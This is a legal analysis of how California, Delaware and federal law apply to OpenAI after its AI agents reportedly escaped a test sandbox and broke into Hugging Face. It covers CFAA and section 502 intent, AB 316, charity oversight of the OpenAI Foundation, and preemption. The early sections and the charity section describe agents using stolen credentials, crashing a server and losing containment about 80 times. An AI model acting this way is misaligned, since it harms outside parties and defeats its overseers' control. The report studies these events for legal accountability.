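The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has a similar purpose. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and people or organizations that suffer certain losses can sue. California could sue if AI agents damaged the state's own computers. But the CFAA does not allow civil suits over negligent software design, so OpenAI could object to any claim that is essentially about a poorly designed sandbox.

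The two laws require different states of mind for different offenses.

| Offense | State of mind about access | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Causing access without permission (section 502) | Knowing | No damage required |
| Obtaining information by unauthorized access (CFAA) | Intentional | No damage required |
| Sending harmful code (CFAA) | The defendant must knowingly send the code | Intentional |
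| Causing damage by unauthorized access (CFAA) | Intentional | Reckless |

### Whose state of mind?

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that the CFAA would probably prohibit the agents' use of stolen credentials and retrieval of information from Hugging Face's systems if a human had done the same. But the defendant would be OpenAI, so a court would have to consider what its people knew and intended.

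In criminal law, a person generally acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, even if they do not know it is illegal, as the legal publication Just Security explains. An engineer who watched agents log in to Hugging Face with stolen credentials and let the test continue could not defend himself by saying he thought research was exempt. An engineer who was asleep and did not know the agents had left the sandbox would have a much better defense.

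Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three situations. A user who tells an agent to break into a company is responsible in the same way as someone who uses any other hacking tool. If a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with strong hacking skills, responsibility may depend on how foreseeable the intrusion was. The firm finds criminal intent hardest to prove when a security agent told to work inside a defined environment leaves it and enters someone else's system. OpenAI's test closely resembles the third situation, although the firm says ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change the analysis.

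Cohen and colleagues think that a case against a developer is plausible under the CFAA's recklessness provision. They think that running a highly capable model on hacking tasks, with safeguards off and a restricted route to the internet, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But they do not fully address the requirement that the unauthorized access be intentional. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor who proved that OpenAI's precautions were reckless would have proved only part of the offense.

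The same distinction limits how far the best-known precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), applies. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, that spread across the early internet in 1988 and crashed many computers. He had not meant it to cause damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the government only had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how OpenAI's conduct is different, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped. The main difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI says it was trying to keep its models contained.

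Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* defends OpenAI by comparing the test to a car crash test in which engineers remove the brakes. It argues that developers routinely remove safeguards to measure hacking ability, and that OpenAI neither told the models to attack Hugging Face nor wanted them to escape. This is a persuasive argument that OpenAI lacked criminal intent, but a weaker defense of its precautions, because a crash test must be contained and the test environment had a known connection to outside software.

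A recent civil ruling suggests that judges will apply the existing laws to AI agents. In March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop (Wu 2026). Amazon had sued under the CFAA and section 502. Alston & Bird notes that the judge focused on Perplexity's continued access after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, and did not require a human to have directed each visit. The order is on hold during an appeal. Unlike OpenAI before July 11, Perplexity chose to send its agent to another company's site and knew that the company objected.

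### Could earlier escapes prove knowledge?

According to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI already knew its agents were "running amok" without proper safeguards. The argument would be that a company knows what will happen if it has repeatedly seen agents leave a test environment and then runs another test in the same environment. Criminal law sometimes treats people as knowing that a result will follow if they were practically certain of it. If, for example, nine of the last ten hacking tests had ended with agents gaining access to outside systems, an operator who started an eleventh without changing anything would struggle to argue that it didn't expect the same result.

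Willful blindness can also establish knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A manager who switched off alerts because he expected them to reveal break-ins would meet this test, but one who never got around to reading them probably would not, because the court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

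OpenAI can reply that knowing about a risk is different from knowing about an intrusion. In the earlier incidents, agents might have reached a harmless web page through flaws that the company then fixed. Bonta has called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, but foreseeability is a test for negligence. If foreseeability were enough for a hacking offense, a company that carelessly left a server open to criminals might be guilty of any crimes they committed with it.

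The dates of the incidents will matter as much as their number. Incidents discovered only after the Hugging Face attack cannot show what the company knew in July, and the behavior it later traced back to May helps the state only if employees recognized it at the time.

Knowledge may also have been split among employees, if one saw agents escape and another approved the next test without hearing about it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report cash transactions. That decision does not bind California courts, and they would have to extend its reasoning to combine scattered log entries into knowledge of a future break-in.

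On the public evidence, a criminal case over the July attack looks weak. A civil claim that borrows section 502 is more likely to succeed because the standard of proof is lower, but it still requires evidence of knowledge. Either case would be much stronger after another similar attack, because OpenAI could no longer say it had not understood what its agents might do.

### AB 316 and the "AI did it" defense

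In civil cases, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it has been in force since January 2026.

Legislators were mostly acting in advance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defense, but described a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried it. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

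Business groups worried that California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) would keep out any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified what defendants can still present, and the enacted text lets them offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The committee had stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

In a case over the July attack, OpenAI could not argue that it is free of responsibility because its agents made their own decisions. It could still argue that:

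- it took reasonable precautions and could not have foreseen the attack
- a flaw in another company's software, or weak security at the target, contributed to the harm
- nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were entering another company's computers.

The last argument is the most important for section 502. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST relies on AB 316 to answer the objection that the agents did the hacking. The law does help to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI. But OpenAI can still deny that it had the knowledge the plaintiff must prove, because AB 316 does not supply that knowledge or remove the requirement. The law should be more useful in a negligence case, where a plaintiff could show that OpenAI was careless with the sandbox, and OpenAI could not argue that its agents' choices were an independent cause that broke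 the link to the harm.

AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases, and its wording is awkward even for Bonta's civil suit. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the state can win a UCL enforcement action without proving that anyone suffered a loss. For the nuisance claim, Bonta can say that the plaintiff is the People of California and that the testing harmed them. If a judge found that AB 316 did not cover the UCL claim, OpenAI could argue that its agents acted autonomously, but the state could answer that its case is about how people at OpenAI set up and supervised the test.

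## What power does the attorney general have over OpenAI as a supervisor of charities?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Attorney General Rob Bonta can therefore ask a court to hold the charity's directors to its purpose, a power he lacks over most other developers. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, used their power over charities to obtain safety commitments when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. But California's agreement with OpenAI does not specifically require the company to report security incidents, and it sets no penalties.

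### Supervising charitable assets

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. The people meant to benefit are often too numerous or scattered to sue, so the attorney general sues on their behalf. For example, if the directors of a children's hospital charity spent donations on a hotel they owned, the attorney general could sue to recover the money.

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities. He can investigate a charity's transactions and go to court to make it comply with the law. He generally has ten years to sue over misused charitable assets, compared with four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

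OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, which complicates California's role. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as its directors' duties. OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a May 2025 letter to Bonta but set aside the arguments about the scope of his authority and which state's law applied. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that Bonta had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mainly operated there.

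The petition cites *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which an appeals court applied California law to a Delaware company's alleged retaliation against its chief executive. That company was not a charity, so the case is of limited use to Bonta. The supervision act is more useful because it covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI later signed an agreement that describes its nonprofit as one of these nonprofits.

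### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit company that developed and sold the AI. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. Jennings opened a review that October, and Bonta investigated too. The reviews gave them influence over other safety issues. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' inappropriate interactions with children and urged the company to "amplify safety", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*

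OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from both offices. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which in Delaware is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest.

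The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, sets out the terms between Bonta's office and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock that gives its board the power to remove the company's directors and the sole power to appoint them. This control lasts only while the Foundation holds the stock, and its board can decide to give it up. Certain changes, including any change to the company's mission, also require the Foundation's written approval.

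That mission, which the nonprofit shares, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Delaware law normally requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Under the agreement, OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission.

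The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of the contract. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all its meetings.

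OpenAI also has several duties to keep the state informed:

- Senior company officials must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and more often as needed.
- Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its special stock rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
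- It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority.

Jennings obtained similar commitments, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### What the commitments add after a security incident

Bonta's office can use the quarterly meetings to ask about incidents, including those too minor to report under SB 53. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for them. Bonta could argue that this includes a useful account of the 80 or so losses of control, but OpenAI could reply that the clause requires general updates, not incident records. A subpoena would be a better way for him to get particular records.

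The agreement also lets Bonta hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. He could not use this provision to bill the Foundation for a technical investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The committee's authority may matter more because it covers development as well as release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. The coalition says this framework applies largely to models the company has released, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. If so, some promises about internal testing may fall outside the framework that SB 53 makes binding, but the committee would still have authority over those tests.

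The public does not know what the committee was told before the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. If the committee knew about these events and did nothing, Bonta could question its oversight. If nobody told it, he could ask why a committee responsible for safety had no reliable way to learn of them.

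The rule about considering only the mission is harder to apply to these decisions. It binds the company's board and the committee's members, and no public evidence shows that they decided to continue the tests. An employee might have continued a test to save money, or because he misunderstood the logs. Even if directors made a bad decision, it would break the rule only if they considered something other than the mission, so Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that commercial interests influenced them.

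The agreement also requires the Foundation's directors to meet their duties of loyalty and care under Delaware law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit for poor oversight proceed after a deadly listeria outbreak linked to an ice cream company, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim would be harder to make against OpenAI, which has a safety committee. A plaintiff would probably have to show that the directors had made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or had set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings.

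### Who could enforce the commitments?

Disputes under the California agreement go to San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement has no schedule of fines, so the most likely remedy is an order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised. A judge could easily tell whether the Foundation had given notice of a change of control, but would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise to have "robust" governance guidelines.

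| Legal basis | Who could sue | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The California agreement | California's attorney general, or the Foundation | An order to carry out a commitment |
| California charity law | California's attorney general, Foundation directors, or someone the attorney general authorizes | An accounting, an injunction, removal of directors or recovery of charitable assets |
| Delaware's commitments and charity law | Delaware's attorney general | Similar orders from a Delaware court |
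| The company's charter and its contracts with the Foundation | The Foundation; stockholders in some cases | An order to follow the charter or contract |

Only the Foundation and the attorney general are parties to the California agreement. Some of the promises in it concern what OpenAI Group will do, such as publishing an annual report on its progress toward the mission. If the company didn't do what was promised, a judge could order the Foundation to use its control over the company's board.

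Bonta could also argue that his decision not to object no longer stands, because it depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. A false statement by OpenAI in 2025 could support that argument, but a security failure in 2026 would not by itself show that OpenAI had misled him. Undoing the restructuring would be difficult now that investors own most of the company.

Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement, even though the charity exists to benefit them. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of trustees sue the majority for allegedly abandoning the charity's purpose. A dissenting director of the Foundation could rely on that case, though there might be a dispute over Delaware law. Others can ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name.

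Bonta's office has refused to give relator status to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, and Shivon Zilis, a former director. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) notified a court of the refusal. The office also declined to join Musk's own suit but stayed involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

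### Has either attorney general invoked them since July 2026?

Neither attorney general is publicly known to have gone to court over the commitments. Bonta's announcement of his September subpoena did not mention the 2025 agreement. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Jennings's department had served its own investigative subpoena. The subpoena does not show that she believes OpenAI broke a commitment. Either office might have raised the commitments in its private meetings with OpenAI.

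Bonta's November lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, possibly because the Foundation controls the company. This does not by itself show that the suit rests on charity law. The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the public nuisance statute. A UCL claim can be based on a violation of charity law, but press accounts of the suit describe no such claim.

Suing the Foundation is also in tension with Bonta's role as a supervisor of charities, because any penalty the Foundation paid would come from assets he is supposed to protect for charitable use. He could reduce this problem by seeking money mainly from OpenAI Group and asking the court to order the Foundation to supervise the company better.

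### Did the attorneys general get enough?

Bonta defended the outcome in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He said that after a year and a half of investigation, his office had won concessions that would keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California. Jennings had hired independent lawyers and financial advisers to examine the deal. Both could point out that OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight entirely. A lawsuit to block the restructuring might have failed, particularly if a judge had accepted OpenAI's arguments about Delaware law.

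Even some critics accept part of this case. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal. There is also some evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance.

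The critics mainly complain that the Foundation is not independent enough to control the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to add another director who served only the nonprofit, and it met that requirement by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. But the nine directors on both boards can still outvote Christiano and Kolter.

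Before the deal, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. That month, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days after employees and investors objected. Directors can thus have the legal power to control a company and still be unable to use it. The new agreement strengthens the directors' legal power, but it cannot guarantee that they will resist similar pressure.

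Critics also doubt that the safety committee has enough help. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Several of the report's authors work for a group that sued OpenAI later in September, so they have a stake in the dispute, but a lack of staff would be a serious weakness. The agreement requires the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree, so the Foundation could ask for safety engineers without renegotiating anything. The *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in claiming that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

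In another complaint, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition told Bonta that OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras was evidence of self-dealing because several OpenAI leaders held Cerebras shares, ArcaMax reported. The coalition cited section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which governs transactions between a nonprofit and its directors. The coalition would have to show that the section applies to a Delaware nonprofit and to a contract apparently made by its for-profit company.

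OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, and a coalition member quoted by the Economic Security Project wants Attorney General Bonta to "revisit his agreement" first. Bonta cannot rewrite the agreement alone, because ending it requires both parties' written consent. He had more bargaining power in 2025, when OpenAI wanted his assurance that he would not object. A share sale would require advance notice to him only if it involved one of the listed changes, such as a reduction in the Foundation's stock rights.

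### Other developers

Bonta has no comparable power over Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that helps choose its directors, but it did not start as a charity and no charity controls it. Google, Meta and xAI are also for-profit businesses. He can supervise charities that these companies fund in California, but this gives him no say over how the companies test their models. For that, he would have to use SB 53 or the laws that apply to businesses generally.

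## Can the federal government or the Constitution stop California's enforcement?

Congress has passed no law that displaces SB 53 or the general laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws through an executive order and federal agencies, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged several of them as unconstitutional. As of late November 2026, neither effort is known to have blocked a California AI law. The state's general laws are harder to challenge than its AI-specific laws, although OpenAI could have a stronger argument if a judge's order went too far.

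### Three forms of preemption

Federal law can preempt state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Whether it does depends on what Congress intended, and courts recognize three forms of preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in a statute. For example, Congress might bar states from requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 53's requirement to publish one would then end, but its whistleblower rules would probably survive. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives two existing examples: Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and it sharply limited their power to regulate emissions from new vehicles.

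Conflict preemption needs no such provision. If a federal rule required developers to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for 60 days and a state law required them to publish it within 15, they could not obey both. A state law also conflicts with federal law if it obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passenger restraint. The US Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under state law for failing to install an airbag. Similarly, if a federal regulator let AI developers choose how to contain their agents, a state court might not be able to require one method.

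Field preemption bars states from regulating an entire subject. If Congress created an agency to license every stage of frontier model training, state rules on training safety might be preempted even if they matched the federal ones. Nuclear power is the closest existing example, but it also shows that general state law can still apply in a field reserved for federal regulation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety.

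None of the three helps OpenAI much today, because the federal government has no licensing system or testing rule for frontier models that California's laws could conflict with.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order makes a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI the policy of the United States. That policy does not cancel any state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president cannot add to that list alone.

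The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum instructing state courts to carry out an international court's judgment about Mexican nationals on death row. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because no treaty or statute authorized it.

A federal agency can preempt state law by adopting a regulation only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The executive order therefore asks officials to draft legislation for Congress and, in the meantime, directs the Justice Department and several agencies to pressure the states.

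### The task force and the funding conditions

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force through an internal memo in January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

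The main objection is that the task force has to win its cases in court. Mondaq notes that creating it did not change any company's legal obligations. A judge will not strike down a state law for being inconsistent with the president's policy, so the task force needs a separate legal ground in each case. Preemption by existing regulations looks like its weakest ground against SB 53, since no federal regulation covers the same subject.

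California seemed a likely target. According to San Jose Inside's *Trump’s New Order Against State AI Regulations Hits CA Efforts*, the state has passed more laws regulating AI since 2016 than any other. The article lists AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm, among the laws that federal agencies might challenge. But the task force does not appear to have sued California. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year's preemption efforts dated November 29, mentions a Justice Department suit only against Colorado's law.

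The executive order also uses federal funding to pressure states. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, including laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An official hostile to SB 53 could put it in that category. States with laws on the list were to lose certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program.

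The Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs order to limit state AI regulations* (2025) reported that the order jeopardized California's entire $1.8 billion from the program. That probably overstates the threat. The condition applies only to "non-deployment" funds, meaning money not needed to build networks, and California had already committed much of its share to specific projects, according to San Jose Inside.

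A second provision, which could reach further, directs agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state with a conflicting AI law would have to agree not to enforce that law while it received the money. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 could go unenforced for years without any court finding it invalid.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money if they are clear, related to the purpose of the funding and not coercive. The executive branch generally needs authority from Congress to impose such conditions. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without that authority. California could make a similar argument. Governor Newsom called the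 order "a con" and, according to the Los Angeles Times, vowed to challenge it in court. Broadband Breakfast describes the broadband condition but does not report that any state has lost money.

The conditions concern AI laws, so they would put much less pressure on the suit against OpenAI. To apply them to that suit, an agency would have to treat the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which predates ChatGPT by decades, as an AI law.

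Finally, the order directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. On paper, this measure comes closest to covering what SB 53 requires. But the commission regulates communications by wire, radio and satellite, and it would have to show that Congress gave it power over how companies test AI. In a similar dispute, the Ninth Circuit held in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) that because the commission had given up its authority to impose net neutrality rules on internet providers, it could not stop California from adopting its own.

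### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried a different approach based on a statute it already enforces. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI systems that give deliberately distorted answers.

The argument is that consumers expect an AI system to pursue accuracy or whatever goal they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one. A state law that forces a company to do this therefore conflicts with the FTC Act. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) applied this argument to Colorado's AI Act, calling such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

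Critics have objected to each step. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that a company does not deceive consumers by complying with a state law meant to protect them, and that the FTC lacks the power to preempt such laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. It also warned that vague standards would let officials pressure companies informally. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also have free-speech concerns.

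The theory has another weakness. As Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the theory concerns "undisclosed objectives". If a company told its users that it had adjusted a hiring tool to comply with state law, it would be hard to call the practice deceptive, and the company could obey both laws.

The statement would also have limited legal force. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that it is guidance, not a rule. It could still influence companies that fear an FTC investigation, but a court would have to decide for itself whether the FTC Act preempts a state law. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast.

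Even a final statement would hardly affect California's frontier AI enforcement. SB 53 does not require a model to give different answers. California's suit accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, so the state and the FTC would enforce similar prohibitions. State consumer protection laws have operated alongside the FTC Act for decades.

### What happened in Colorado

The main court challenge to a state AI law in 2026 ended without a ruling on whether the law was valid. The law, Colorado's SB 24-205, was passed in 2024 and was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and healthcare to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination".

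xAI sued in federal court on April 9. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), it argued that the law would force it to change what its Grok model said to suit Colorado's views on fairness. It also objected that the law could apply to a system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

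About two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It based its own claim on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups, such as racial groups, but exempted some AI uses meant to increase diversity. The department argued that this was discrimination. The court allowed the department to intervene.

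Colorado then agreed to a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that in late April a magistrate judge barred the state from penalizing violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to file that request until after the state issued rules or changed the law.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and drops the broad rules on risk assessment and discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision, explain unfavorable results and, on request, have a person review them. Developers must still give documentation to the businesses that use their systems.

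The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI had attacked, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* noted that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law as well. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the change, because Colorado had already delayed its law and tried to amend it over two years.

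The FTC still used the old law as its example in July, seven weeks after Polis had signed the replacement.

The Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge refused to block the law in September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) attributes the decision mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

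These cases offer little guidance for California because SB 53 does not regulate discrimination or sexual images, and the equal protection argument does not obviously apply to it. However, Colorado's experience shows that a federal challenge can contribute to a state's retreat before any judge rules.

### Does California burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This principle is called the dormant Commerce Clause. AI developers could invoke it to challenge California's enforcement, since a model trained in one state may serve customers in all fifty.

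The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. They said they would have to change how they raised pigs for sale anywhere in the country. The Supreme Court let the law stand.

All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it in practice controls business in other states. They disagreed about a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices ruled for California, some because they thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against animal welfare, and some because they thought the farmers had not shown a substantial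 burden. Most of the justices kept the *Pike* test, so companies can still use it to challenge state laws.

SB 53 should pass both parts of this inquiry. It treats developers inside and outside California alike, and many of the companies it covers are Californian. It largely requires developers to write documents, follow them and file reports. Several developers, including xAI, published safety frameworks before the law required them to, so it would be difficult to call the burden clearly excessive. A court would probably want evidence of actual conflicts between state laws before accepting the objection that fifty states might each demand a different framework.

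SB 53's one weak point is that its definition of a frontier developer does not require any connection to California. If the state tried to penalize a company that trained its model in Texas and had no office, customers or users in California, the company would have a strong constitutional objection. *Ross* did not approve direct regulation of out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A court could avoid the problem by reading SB 53 to cover only developers that do business in California, which would leave it in force against the companies that matter most.

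The suit against OpenAI is easier to defend under *Ross*. The UCL and the nuisance statutes apply equally to local and out-of-state businesses. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California has an ordinary interest in how a company there runs dangerous tests. *Ross* permits indirect effects in other states, which would include higher prices for OpenAI's products in Ohio if better sandboxes caused them.

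### Can California make developers disclose risks?

The First Amendment restricts laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are relatively lenient when a state requires a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own products or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel other kinds of speech, requiring the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

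*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) involved a disclosure law that fell into the second group. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because this part of the law required companies to express opinions on politically contested subjects, and it held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those provisions.

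xAI's current challenge to AB 2013 is a closer comparison. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). To win on trade secrets, xAI had to show that the information the law covered was secret and valuable. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* says xAI's claim was too abstract. The ruling was preliminary. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training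 data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI had to show that success was likely.

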